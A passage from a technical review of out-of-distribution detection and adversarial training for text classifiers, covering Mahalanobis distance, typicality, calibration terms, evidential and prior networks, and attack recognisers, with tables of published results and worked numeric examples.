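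|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, LSTM | 0.914 | 0.977 | 0.835 |
| MSP, CNN | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| Mahalanobis, CNN | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.871 |
| MSP, RoBERTa | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| Mahalanobis, RoBERTa | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.976 |

Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa came first on all three, but much of its lead over the likelihood ratio comes from RoBERTa itself. On CLINC150, switching to RoBERTa raised MSP's score by 0.030, and replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance added another 0.013. The smaller gain still mattered in practice, because it cut the share of supported requests flagged by mistake from 11.6% to 6.8% when the detector caught 95% of OOD requests. Mahalanobis distance also needs suitable vectors, since with the CNN it did worse than MSP on SNIPS.

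Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the success to how fine-tuning arranges the vectors. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In RoBERTa, the similarity between CLINC150 requests and their own class mean averaged 0.96, while the similarity between the means of different classes averaged about 0. In the CNN, the class means were closer together, with an average similarity of 0.35. Unsupported requests are easier to detect when the classes form tight clusters with wide gaps between them.

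An unsupported request that closely resembles a supported one can still fall inside a cluster. CLINC150 has a class for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". It also confused a question about an actress's age with the supported question "how old are you?", which asks about the assistant. Some apparent errors were labeling mistakes in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast labeled OOD although the system supported weather questions.

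These experiments used thousands of training requests, and the distance works less well with only a few. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on five requests for each of ROSTD's 12 classes. The resulting 60 vectors, each of 768 numbers, don't vary in most directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. A common substitute, the pseudoinverse, ignores those directions, so a text could differ from the training data in one of them and still get a distance of zero.

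With the covariance from those 60 requests, the AUROC was 0.850. When Talur and colleagues kept the same network but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 requests, it rose to 0.989, so the network's vectors were already good enough. A developer with only 60 requests can instead blend the covariance with a simpler matrix, a method known as shrinkage:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α × (average variance) × I

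where I is the identity matrix. With α = 0.1, for example, variances of 4 and 0 become 3.8 and 0.2, and the inverse exists again. In the main comparison on ROSTD, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.944, slightly above the energy score at 0.939 and MSP at 0.921. On CLINC150, whose 150 classes supply more vectors even at five requests each, it made little difference, and the energy score did equally well.

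### Pretrained or fine-tuned vectors

Fine-tuning helps a classifier separate the known classes, but it can make out-of-distribution text harder to recognise. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) compared vectors from the original pretrained RoBERTa with vectors from versions fine-tuned on the ID data. In both cases, they computed the means and covariance from ID texts. They tested 20 Newsgroups as the ID data against seven other datasets, IMDB against SST-2, and one set of HuffPost news categories against another. The table shows AUROC for some of these pairs, and its fine-tuned results are for models trained as ordinary classifiers.

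| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, pretrained | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| News, some classes | News, other classes | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

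Pretrained vectors separated different datasets almost perfectly. With Mahalanobis distance, six of the seven newsgroup pairs had an AUROC of 1.000. The exception was IMDB, whose reviews are closer in length to newsgroup posts than most of the other texts are. Differences in length and format, which the experiment did not control for, may therefore have made the other pairs easier to separate.

When the two sets of classes came from the same news site, the order reversed. Pretrained vectors with Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing, and fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.877. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the vectors are arranged. In the pretrained model, the class means of the news data were on average only 3 degrees apart, while a typical text was 9 degrees from its own class mean. Texts from the news site formed one cluster, and new categories fell inside it.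 After one pass of fine-tuning, the class means were 89 degrees apart and texts were 34 degrees from their own class means.

Fine-tuning broke up that single cluster, which had helped detect text from other sources. Uppaal and colleagues found that OOD texts then ended up in the gaps between the class clusters they most resembled. This matches the earlier contrast between perplexity and MSP. Pretrained vectors, like perplexity, respond strongly to background features, while fine-tuned vectors respond more to features relevant to the labels.

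A developer may want both accurate labels and reliable detection of new sources. Stopping fine-tuning early preserves some of the pretrained network's arrangement of representations. In one variant with 20 Newsgroups and RTE, the AUROC was 0.955 after one pass through the data and 0.919 after ten. Training only a new output layer on the unchanged network gave 61% accuracy on the newsgroups, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Another option is to use the fine-tuned network for labels and the pretrained one for detecting new sources, but this requires running two networks, and the pretrained detector would also flag harmless background shifts.

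Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances did better than MSP and the energy score across all three ways of fine-tuning that Uppaal and colleagues tried. On the news data with pretrained vectors, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.816 and Mahalanobis distance 0.550, so the vectors held information about the new categories that Mahalanobis distance, which relies on a Gaussian fit, did not capture.

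### What averaging loses

A network produces one vector for each token, but the detector needs one for the whole text. Uppaal and colleagues used the vector of a special token at the start. Detectors for summarisation and translation models often average all the token vectors, but *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows with an artificial example that averaging can remove the difference between ID and OOD texts. Each ID text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No OOD token vector is close to an ID one, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no density over the averages can distinguish them.

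AP-OOD replaces the plain average of token vectors with a weighted one. It learns several directions w and, for each direction, gives each token vector z a weight proportional to exp(β wᵀz). It then squares the difference between the weighted average of wᵀz in the new text and in the training data, and sums these squares over all directions. When β = 0, every token has equal weight, and if there are also as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

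In the artificial example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The two tokens of an ID text have wᵀz = 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the weighted average is 1.93. The two tokens of an OOD text both have wᵀz = 0, so the weighted average is 0. The squared difference from the training data is about 0 for the ID text and 3.7 for the OOD text.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of model. The first was Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Its OOD data came from 4chan, Twitter, company reports, clinical notes and articles on long COVID. The second summarised BBC news, and the third translated English into French. The table shows average AUROC. For the summarisation and translation models, the scores are computed on the output, so perplexity measures how predictable the summary or translation was to the model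 that produced it.

| Task | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |
| Summarisation | 0.638 | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| Translation | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.774 |

With Pythia, perplexity beat Mahalanobis distance on four of the five OOD datasets. On 4chan posts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.353, so it usually ranked them as more familiar than text from the Pile. A single Gaussian probably describes the Pile poorly, because it must be wide enough to cover the Pile's many sources.

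Whether perplexity or Mahalanobis distance works better depends on the task. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to aleatoric uncertainty. A news article has many valid summaries, so a model can be unsure of its next word even on familiar input. In translation, the source sentence constrains the output much more, so an unpredictable output is a better sign of unfamiliar input.

AP-OOD had the best average each time, but its lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Hofmann and colleagues chose β and the number of directions by testing each version on an additional set of outliers, a step that plain Mahalanobis distance does not require. On five of the eight translation datasets, at least one simpler score beat AP-OOD. On 4chan posts, it had a much higher AUROC than perplexity (0.880 to 0.651), but with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID texts, it also accepted 88% of the posts,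 while perplexity accepted 73%. Pythia-160M is also tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

The same experiments tested relative Mahalanobis distance, with additional text as the background. It raised the average AUROC from 0.860 to 0.975 on summaries and from 0.715 to 0.791 on translations, but lowered the translation score on legal texts from 0.642 to 0.304. The translation model's training data included parliamentary and United Nations documents, so legal text may have resembled that data more than it resembled the background text from the web.

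Scoring the input has a practical advantage for models that generate text, because a system can reject an out-of-distribution input before generation starts. For a batch of 32 texts, the summarisation model took about 28 milliseconds to encode the input and 35 seconds to generate output of a fixed length. Mahalanobis distance added half a millisecond, and AP-OOD added about seven milliseconds.

### When the distance ranks texts backwards

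The low score on 4chan posts is a reversal, like those seen with likelihood. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) studied such reversals in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Saghir used nine features that summarise how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, instead of one layer's raw vector. The detector measured each text's distance from the centre of 200 to 250 normal examples, again using a covariance matrix.

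Saghir first controlled for length by comparing normal and OOD texts within the same ranges of token counts. With this change alone, some detectors no longer looked successful. The AUROC of one spam detector, which also used internal representations, fell from 0.919 to 0.530. Scores built from hidden vectors can still reflect a text's length, even though the vectors have a fixed size.

After matching, the distance ranked hateful posts as slightly more familiar than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.444. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did contain useful information. Results for toxic conversations were similar, at 0.457 for the distance and 0.656 for the classifier.

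The cause lies in how a group's average distance from the reference centre breaks down:

mean squared distance = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread of the group

Suppose ID texts are centred on the reference point with a variance of 4, and OOD texts are centred 1 unit away with a variance of 1. The mean squared distance from the reference point is then 4 for the ID texts and 1² + 1 = 2 for the OOD texts. The OOD texts are usually closer to the reference point, even though their centre is farther from it. Saghir found this combination for hateful and toxic texts. Repetitive text can get a high likelihood for a similar reason.

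Adjusting the spread does not always improve detection. Saghir moved the OOD points towards or away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the normal points. The AUROC for hateful posts rose to 0.545, but for spam, which had been more spread out than normal messages, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment also required labels, so a working detector could not use it. The rankings for spam and for attempts to bypass a model's safety training were not reversed, and ten earlier evaluations produced no further clear reversal. Where reversals did occur, the AUROC was close to 0.5, so the scores were weak detectors in either direction.

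### Typicality among hidden vectors

Hidden vectors can have a typical set too. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) encoded 10,000 harmless instructions as vectors of 1,024 numbers and found that most lay in a thin shell around the mean. In detecting 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the shape of the data, had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance.

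The T3 detector measures how typical a text is by looking at its neighbours. Three pretrained encoders each turn the text into a vector, and for each encoder T3 calculates four statistics, such as whether the text falls within the neighbourhood of any safe text and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. A density model trained only on the statistics of safe texts then scores the resulting 12 numbers. Two of the four statistics also depend on the other texts under test, so a text's score can change with the batch it is tested in.

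T3 learned from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. The better of its two versions had an AUROC of at least 0.963 on all six datasets of toxic and hateful text. On XSTest, which pairs short harmless questions with similarly worded harmful ones, the two versions scored only 0.580 and 0.679, so typicality helped little where harmful requests looked like ordinary ones.

The safe and harmful texts came from different datasets, so the detector may have scored highly by recognising the kind of text. The safe texts were instructions to an assistant, and many of the harmful ones were social-media posts or reader comments. Two results on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments, show how much this may matter. Ganguly and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.968 for toxic comments when the ID data were harmless instructions. Saghir's distance scored 0.467 when the ID data were non-toxic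 comments from the same collection. The detectors also differ, so it is uncertain whether the choice of ID data explains the whole gap. Still, a developer who wants to screen comments on a website would learn more from a test in which the acceptable texts are also comments from that site.

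## How does training on adversarial examples change what a model is sure of?

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, whereas perplexity and distances between hidden vectors are separate scores that leave its confidence unchanged. Such a score may flag a book review while the classifier still reports a probability of 0.99 for its label. In adversarial training, the developer adds inputs altered to make the model fail and uses the loss function to specify what the model should output for them. Depending on that choice, the same inputs can make the model more or less confident near its training data.

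### Finding the worst nearby input

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss over the training data. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln p(y | x), the negative log-probability of the correct label. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each input with the highest loss in a small neighbourhood around it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δ_i| ≤ ε

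Here x is a vector, δ is the change to it, and ε limits how much each number in x can change. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand the attack. Training alternates between the two because each adjustment changes which nearby inputs the model handles worst.

This works directly for images, whose pixels can become slightly brighter or darker, but a word cannot be changed by such small amounts. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, note that the common gradient-based attacks therefore cannot generate altered texts. Like many others, they instead alter the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a network. The alternative is to replace whole words, as TextFooler does.

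A small example shows both approaches. Suppose a film review consists of the single word "superb", whose embedding is (1, 0.5), and the classifier computes the probability of "favourable" from a score z:

z = 2 × (first number) − (second number), and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The review has z = 1.5 and p = 0.82, so the loss for the correct label is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. The fast gradient sign method, a common shortcut for the inner maximisation, takes one step:

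1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. Here it is −(1 − p) × (2, −1), or about (−0.36, 0.18).
2. Keep only the signs, which gives (−1, +1). Lowering the first number and raising the second both increase the loss.
3. Multiply by ε and add the result to the embedding. With ε = 0.3, the new embedding is (0.7, 0.8).

The score is now 0.6, the probability of "favourable" is 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. With ε = 0.6, the embedding would be (0.4, 1.1) and the score would be −0.3, so the predicted label would change.

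A word-swapping attack can only use real words. If "splendid" has the embedding (0.9, 0.6) and "striking" has (0.4, 1.0), their scores are 1.2 and −0.2, so the attack picks "striking". A review of 20 words with ten possible substitutes for each has about 7 × 10^20 versions, which is too many to try, so attackers usually change one word at a time and keep the changes that do the most damage.

Altering embeddings takes much less computation, because one gradient gives the direction for every word at once. But the new point (0.7, 0.8) doesn't match any word, so the model trains on inputs that no user could type. Word swaps produce real text, but they can change its meaning. If most synonym attacks alter the meaning, as Hauser and colleagues concluded, then training on them with the original labels would teach the model some wrong labels.

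### Three possible targets

After the attack, the developer has to decide what the model should output at the altered point. For the embedding (0.7, 0.8), where the classifier gives "favourable" a probability of 0.65, the choices are these:

| Target for the altered input | Effect of training at that point |
|---|---|
| The true label, "favourable" | Raises the probability from 0.65 towards 1 |
| A uniform distribution over the labels | Lowers the probability from 0.65 towards 0.5 |
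| A separate label, "adversarial" | Trains a recogniser of altered inputs |

Studies of these methods report gains in "uncertainty" or "reliability", but these terms can mean different things. Better calibration means the model's confidence more closely matches its accuracy on in-distribution (ID) text. Better out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means a score separates ID text from OOD text more reliably. Greater robustness means the model gives the correct label more often under attack.

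A method can improve calibration, detection of unusual text, or robustness to attacks without improving the other two. If a film-review classifier is 95% confident and 80% accurate, reducing all its confidences to 80% calibrates it, but does not help it detect an unfamiliar book review or resist a synonym attack. A model that gives each label a 50% probability on every altered review helps a developer detect attacks, but it is not robust because it no longer gives the correct label.

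### Staying confident near the training data

With the true label as the target, adversarial training smooths the model's predictions. It asks for a high probability not only at a training text but everywhere within ε of it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as one part of a method for estimating uncertainty. They train several networks, five by default, from different random starting points and average their predictions. Each network minimises the sum of two losses with the same label:

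loss(x, y) + loss(x′, y)

where x′ is the result of one gradient-sign step. They set ε to 1% of the range of each input value.

Ideally, the smoothing would cover every direction around x, but if each of D numbers can go up or down, there are 2^D directions. For a vector of 768 numbers, that is more than 10^231. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that the adversarial direction is a better choice than a random one because the loss is known to rise along it. If a score has 768 weights of size 0.1, an adversarial step with ε = 0.01 changes it by 0.77 because the small changes add up, while a random step of the same size typically changes it by only 0.03 because most of them cancel.

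The experiments used images and tables of numbers, not text, and adversarial training helped unevenly. For handwritten digits, it improved accuracy and two measures of probability quality at every ensemble size, and it did better than random perturbations. For house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. This may be because the classes were already well separated, though Lakshminarayanan and colleagues leave this open.

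On ten regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, the adversarial step made no significant difference overall. On one of them, about ship propulsion, it clearly made a single network's predictions worse, raising the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) from −5.65 to −4.08.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also took networks trained on digits and tested them on pictures of letters, which belong to none of the known classes. The entropy of the predictions on letters rose as they added networks to the ensemble, and rose slightly faster with adversarial training. This improved OOD detection, but most of the gain came from the ensemble. Networks with different starting points tend to make similar predictions on familiar inputs and different predictions on unfamiliar ones, so averaging them spreads probability across more classes when the input is unfamiliar. The researchers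 conclude that adversarial training helps on some datasets and some measures but is not always necessary.

The adversarial step adds so little doubt about OOD inputs because its objective constrains the model only within ε of the training data, and there it trains the model to be more confident. In the two-number example, a text with the embedding (10, 5) lies far from "superb", but its score is 15 and its probability of "favourable" is 0.9999997. Adversarial training would discourage large weights, because an attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of their sizes. But even if it halved both weights, the probability would still be 0.9994. Hu and Khan cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, can likewise become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

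### Doubting inputs just outside the data

A developer can directly train a model to be uncertain about text outside its training data. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a pretrained network can be more accurate even though its confidence is a less reliable guide to its accuracy. On 15 categories of newsgroup posts, fine-tuned BERT was more accurate than an older CNN (87.4% versus 83.9%), but its calibration error was also higher (9.5% versus 4.0%).

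The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured within groups of predictions that have similar confidence and weighted by group size. If 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8%.

Kong and colleagues picture real text as occupying a thin region of the embedding space, which they call the data manifold. They add two terms to the ordinary loss, one for artificial points on the manifold and one for points off it:

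total loss = classification loss + λ_on × R_on + λ_off × R_off

R_on changes each number in a training text's embedding by at most 0.0001 to bring the text's hidden vector closer to that of another training text. It also mixes the two texts' labels in a ratio of 90 to 10. If one review is favourable and the other unfavourable, the target becomes 0.9 and 0.1, so the model learns not to be entirely certain. These points are not adversarial in the usual sense, because the change is chosen to bring one text closer to another, not to increase the loss.

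For R_off, they start from the same training text and take a gradient-sign step that raises the loss, to a distance of 0.001. The target is a uniform distribution, because R_off is the negative entropy of the prediction:

R_off = −H(p(y | x″)) = sum over k of p(y = k | x″) × ln p(y = k | x″)

where x″ is the new point. With two labels, the term is −0.33 when the model answers 90/10 and −0.69 when it answers 50/50, so minimising it pushes the model towards 50/50. The reasoning is that adversarial directions point away from the manifold, so a large enough step along one should leave the region of real text and resemble OOD data.

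How far an altered embedding must be from a real text to count as unfamiliar is a matter of judgement. Kong and colleagues used an off-manifold step of 0.001. They also tried virtual adversarial training (VAT), which trains the model to keep its original prediction at nearby altered points, and considered step sizes of up to 0.001 for it. An embedding 0.001 away from a real text can thus serve as a familiar input in VAT and as an unfamiliar one in off-manifold training. Making the off-manifold step too small left the model underconfident on ordinary text, and making it too large worsened OOD detection.

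They tested BERT classifiers for newsgroup posts, scientific articles (WOS) and Yahoo questions. For each source, the OOD data came either from a different dataset or from withheld classes. The OOD score in the table runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| ID data | OOD data | ECE, BERT | ECE, both terms | OOD score, BERT | OOD score, VAT | OOD score, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
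| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 11.6% | 4.4% | 21.7 | 29.6 | 63.9 |
| 15 newsgroups | Other 5 newsgroups | 9.2% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| WOS | News articles | 6.7% | 3.0% | 49.8 | 54.6 | 71.1 |
| WOS, 100 classes | WOS, other 34 | 6.8% | 3.2% | 23.1 | 23.4 | 35.6 |
| Yahoo | Yelp | 10.5% | 3.4% | 13.9 | 17.7 | 29.4 |
| Yahoo, 8 classes | Yahoo, other 2 | 10.1% | 3.0% | 8.4 | 7.4 | 14.9 |

The two terms more than halved the calibration error each time and left accuracy almost unchanged. They also gave the highest OOD detection scores on all six pairs, though the scores for withheld newsgroups and Yahoo classes remained very low. VAT, which keeps the model confident on nearby inputs, lowered the calibration error on three datasets and raised it on the other three. It improved OOD detection on five of the six pairs, but by much less than the two terms did. Smoothing may therefore make the model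 somewhat less certain, even though its objective does not train for this.

A simpler method achieves part of the improvement. Penalising confident predictions on the ordinary training texts alone raised the score for withheld newsgroups to 8.8 and the score for withheld Yahoo classes to 13.8, so most of the gain on those two pairs did not require adversarial examples. On 20 Newsgroups and SST-2, the score with the penalty was 47.0, well short of 63.9. Kong and colleagues tuned the competing methods for low calibration error, so tuning them for OOD detection might give better results.

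Removing one term at a time shows that calibration and OOD detection had partly different causes. The table gives results for two of the pairs. For the on-manifold term alone, it shows results from the better-performing step sizes.

| Training | ECE, 20 Newsgroups | OOD score, SST-2 | ECE, 15 newsgroups | OOD score, other 5 newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.6% | 21.7 | 9.2% | 2.7 |
| Off-manifold term only | 8.0% | 55.4 | 6.5% | 6.2 |
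| On-manifold term only | 4.4% | 43.9 | 2.8% | 7.9 |
| Both terms | 4.4% | 63.9 | 3.7% | 9.7 |

Most of the calibration gain comes from the on-manifold term, even though its points are not adversarial. The on-manifold term also helped more with detecting new classes from the same dataset, but the off-manifold term helped more with text from another dataset. None of these tests included an attack on the classifier, so they don't measure robustness.

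To score OOD detection, Kong and colleagues flag every text on which the model's confidence is below a threshold, compute the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of OOD texts flagged, and average it over 50 thresholds up to 0.5. They chose this measure because AUROC doesn't reflect the actual confidence values. In their example, two models both give ID inputs confidences of 0.90 and 0.95. The first gives OOD inputs 0.80 and 0.85, and the second gives them 0.10 and 0.15. Both have an AUROC of 1, but the first scores 0 on the new measure and the second scores 77.

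The measure suits a system with a fixed rule, such as sending the input to a person whenever confidence is below 0.5. A developer who sets the threshold on held-out in-distribution text could use either model equally well. The measure would be useless for a classifier with two labels, because its top probability can never fall below 0.5.

The measure rewards low confidence itself, so a method can raise the score without better separating ID from OOD text. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw outputs by one constant, raised the score for 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 from 21.7 to 32.6. With two labels, dividing by a constant cannot change the order in which MSP ranks texts. In Hu and Khan's tests with a classifier of SST film reviews, the AUROC was identical with and without temperature scaling on all five OOD datasets.

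However, the same tests suggest that the two manifold terms do improve detection. Hu and Khan retrained BERT with them and compared its AUROC, averaged over five OOD datasets, with that of MSP on an ordinary classifier. The average rose from 0.918 to 0.957 with newsgroup posts as the ID data, from 0.635 to 0.768 with TREC (questions in 50 classes), and from 0.756 to 0.818 with SST. AUROC fell for some individual pairs of datasets, such as from 0.792 to 0.742 for SST against text from a translation benchmark.

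### Doubt as a lack of evidence

A classifier could give two labels equal probability because the text contains evidence for both, as in a restaurant review that calls the place bad but the food acceptable for its price, or because it contains evidence for neither, as in a sentence about deep learning. Hu and Khan use a classifier that distinguishes these cases by estimating the amount of evidence for each label.

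For K labels, the network outputs amounts of evidence r_1, …, r_K, none of them negative. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of label probabilities is. With S as the sum of the α_k, the expected probability of label k and the vacuity, or lack of evidence, are

p(y = k | x) = α_k / S

vacuity = K / S

| Case | α | Label probabilities | Vacuity |
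|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence for one label | (1, 99) | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Strong evidence for both labels | (50, 50) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.02 |
| No evidence | (1, 1) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 |

MSP gives the last two cases the same score, but vacuity separates them. High vacuity corresponds roughly to epistemic uncertainty and conflicting evidence to aleatoric uncertainty. Here, a single network estimates both, instead of several networks.

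Nothing in the labels of the training data tells the network how much evidence an unfamiliar text should supply. Hu and Khan therefore add three terms to the classification loss:

total loss = classification loss + β_in × vacuity(ID texts) − β_oe × vacuity(outliers) − β_ad × vacuity(off-manifold points)

The outliers are sentences from Wikipedia. The off-manifold points come from moving the embeddings by a gradient-sign step of size 0.01, ten times the earlier step size. The loss is lower when vacuity is low on ID texts and high on both the outliers and the off-manifold points. The table gives AUROC with BERT, averaged over the same five OOD datasets.

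| ID data | MSP | Evidence only | With off-manifold points | With Wikipedia outliers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.918 | 0.689 | 0.953 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| TREC | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.827 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| SST | 0.756 | 0.690 | 0.895 | 0.878 | 0.919 |

The evidential classifier on its own was a weak detector and did worse than MSP on two of the three datasets. It can express a lack of evidence, but it has to learn when to do so through training. On 20 Newsgroups and TREC, training with real outliers worked better for this than training with off-manifold points, and adding those points to the outliers made almost no further difference.

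The off-manifold points were more useful when the OOD text was close to the ID text. For example, SST (ID) and IMDB (OOD) both consist of film reviews. On this pair, Wikipedia outliers gave an AUROC of 0.795, off-manifold points gave 0.959, and the two together gave 0.977. This makes sense because an adversarial step starts from a film review and stays near it, whereas Wikipedia sentences are much farther away. But in experiments by Arora and colleagues, perplexity from a small GPT-2 had reached 0.979 on a similar pair without any change to the classifier.

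Training on off-manifold points can also make detection worse. With TREC as the ID data, it lowered the AUROC from 0.860 to 0.686 on short sentences from SNLI and from 0.910 to 0.592 on image descriptions. It gave no significant improvement with GRUs and LSTMs, older networks without BERT's pretraining, and Hu and Khan attribute this to less informative embeddings. A step size of 0.01 worked best in all of their experiments, which they illustrate with the SST and IMDB pair, so OOD test data may have influenced the choice. A developer without such data might do less well. It is uncertain how far these results apply to the much larger generative models now in use, which do not choose from a short list of labels.

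Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, use a Dirichlet distribution to combine doubt with a correct answer. Their networks classify images. For each input, the target has α = β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, and the value of β depends on the kind of input. With ten classes, their example settings give the following targets:

| Input | β | Probability of the correct class | K / S |
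|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 100 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial image | 1 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| OOD image | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The target for an adversarial image is nearly flat but still favours the correct class. A network that learned this target perfectly would label the image correctly despite the attack, and its low total evidence would be a sign that something was wrong.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's Dirichlet distribution to the target. Earlier prior networks measured the divergence in the other direction, which worked poorly for ambiguous inputs. Suppose half of the annotators give an image one label and half give it another, so the targets are (101, 1) and (1, 101). The earlier loss spreads the distribution to cover both targets, as if the network had no evidence. The reversed loss averages the parameters to (51, 51), which correctly represents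 plenty of evidence for both labels. On CIFAR-10, this change reduced the error rate from 14.7% to 7.5%, slightly below the 8.0% of an ordinary network.

The reversed loss also improved OOD detection, but in those experiments the network trained on real OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.982, compared with 0.895 for an ensemble of five networks. But with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as the ID data, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was only 0.578, compared with 0.765 for the ensemble. Malinin and Gales attribute this lower score partly to an unsuitable choice of OOD training images.

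A separate experiment tested adversarial training against attackers who know how the detector works. Each attack tried to change the predicted class to the second most likely one while leaving the network's uncertainty unchanged. The only attacks used in training took a single gradient step, but the tests used up to 1,000 steps. The detector's threshold was set so that the share of successful attacks it accepts equals the share of natural images it rejects, and this share is the error rate. An attacker can raise it to at most 0.5, where every attack succeeds and the detector is only guessing.

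On CIFAR-10, attackers reached 0.5 against an ordinary network and against one with standard adversarial training, but only 0.25 against the prior network after 1,000 steps. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. The gain combines robustness and attack detection, and it is mainly an increase in the computation an attacker needs. All of the attacks limited the largest change to any pixel, and Malinin and Gales leave open how the method would do against attacks with other limits. Word swaps would be a very different test because they change a few words completely and leave the rest alone.

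### Recognising altered words

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and train another model to find the alterations. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, developed a system of this kind called DISP. It processes a text before the classifier does, in three stages:

1. A discriminator estimates for each token how likely it is that an attacker changed it.
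2. For each suspicious token, a second model uses the surrounding words to estimate the embedding of the original word.
3. A nearest-neighbour search finds a real word whose embedding is close to the estimate, and this word replaces the suspicious one.

In the earlier example, an attacker changed "superb" to "striking". If the discriminator flags "striking" and the second model estimates an original embedding of (0.95, 0.55), the search could return either "superb" or "splendid", which are equally close to that estimate. Both words have scores well above 0, so the classifier would give the correct label again.

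Zhou and colleagues found that DISP blocked attacks significantly better than the comparison methods on two benchmark datasets. This result shows a gain in robustness but does not imply better calibration, because the classifier's confidence on ordinary text stays the same unless DISP changes a word by mistake.

In sentiment tasks, words can be hard to restore from their context. "The acting was …" can continue with "superb" or "terrible", and a short review may not contain enough clues to recover the original opinion. A longer review usually has more. A developer who only wants a warning could skip the replacement and flag the text for a person to read.

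However, using the discriminator to flag whole texts requires a very low error rate per token. If it wrongly flags 1% of unaltered tokens, and the errors are independent, about 87% of ordinary 200-token reviews will contain at least one false flag. To keep that share at 5%, the rate per token would have to be about 0.03%. Requiring several suspicious tokens per review would reduce false alarms, but it would miss attacks that change only one or two words.

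The larger problem is that a recogniser may miss attacks that differ from those in its training data. A recogniser trained on ordinary text and one kind of attack in effect estimates a likelihood ratio with that attack as p_out, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma's guarantee does not cover other attacks. If all the training attacks insert rare synonyms, the recogniser may learn to look for rare words and miss an attack that swaps common ones. The classifier that Ren and colleagues trained to spot randomly damaged data similarly transferred poorly to natural OOD data, though they did not test it on attacks.

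An attacker may also know about the recogniser. Malinin and Gales cite Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and argue that researchers should test every detector against attacks designed to evade it. For text, an attacker with access to the discriminator could try many synonyms and keep only those that change the label without being detected. Training on these new attacks would help against them, but the attacker could then search for others.

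## Can generated examples stand in for missing out-of-distribution data?

A detector trained on real OOD text can be very accurate, as Arora and colleagues found when they used word counts to detect background shift. But Lang and colleagues argue that language allows too many combinations for anyone to collect OOD text covering them all, and that training on a small sample can bias the detector towards that sample.

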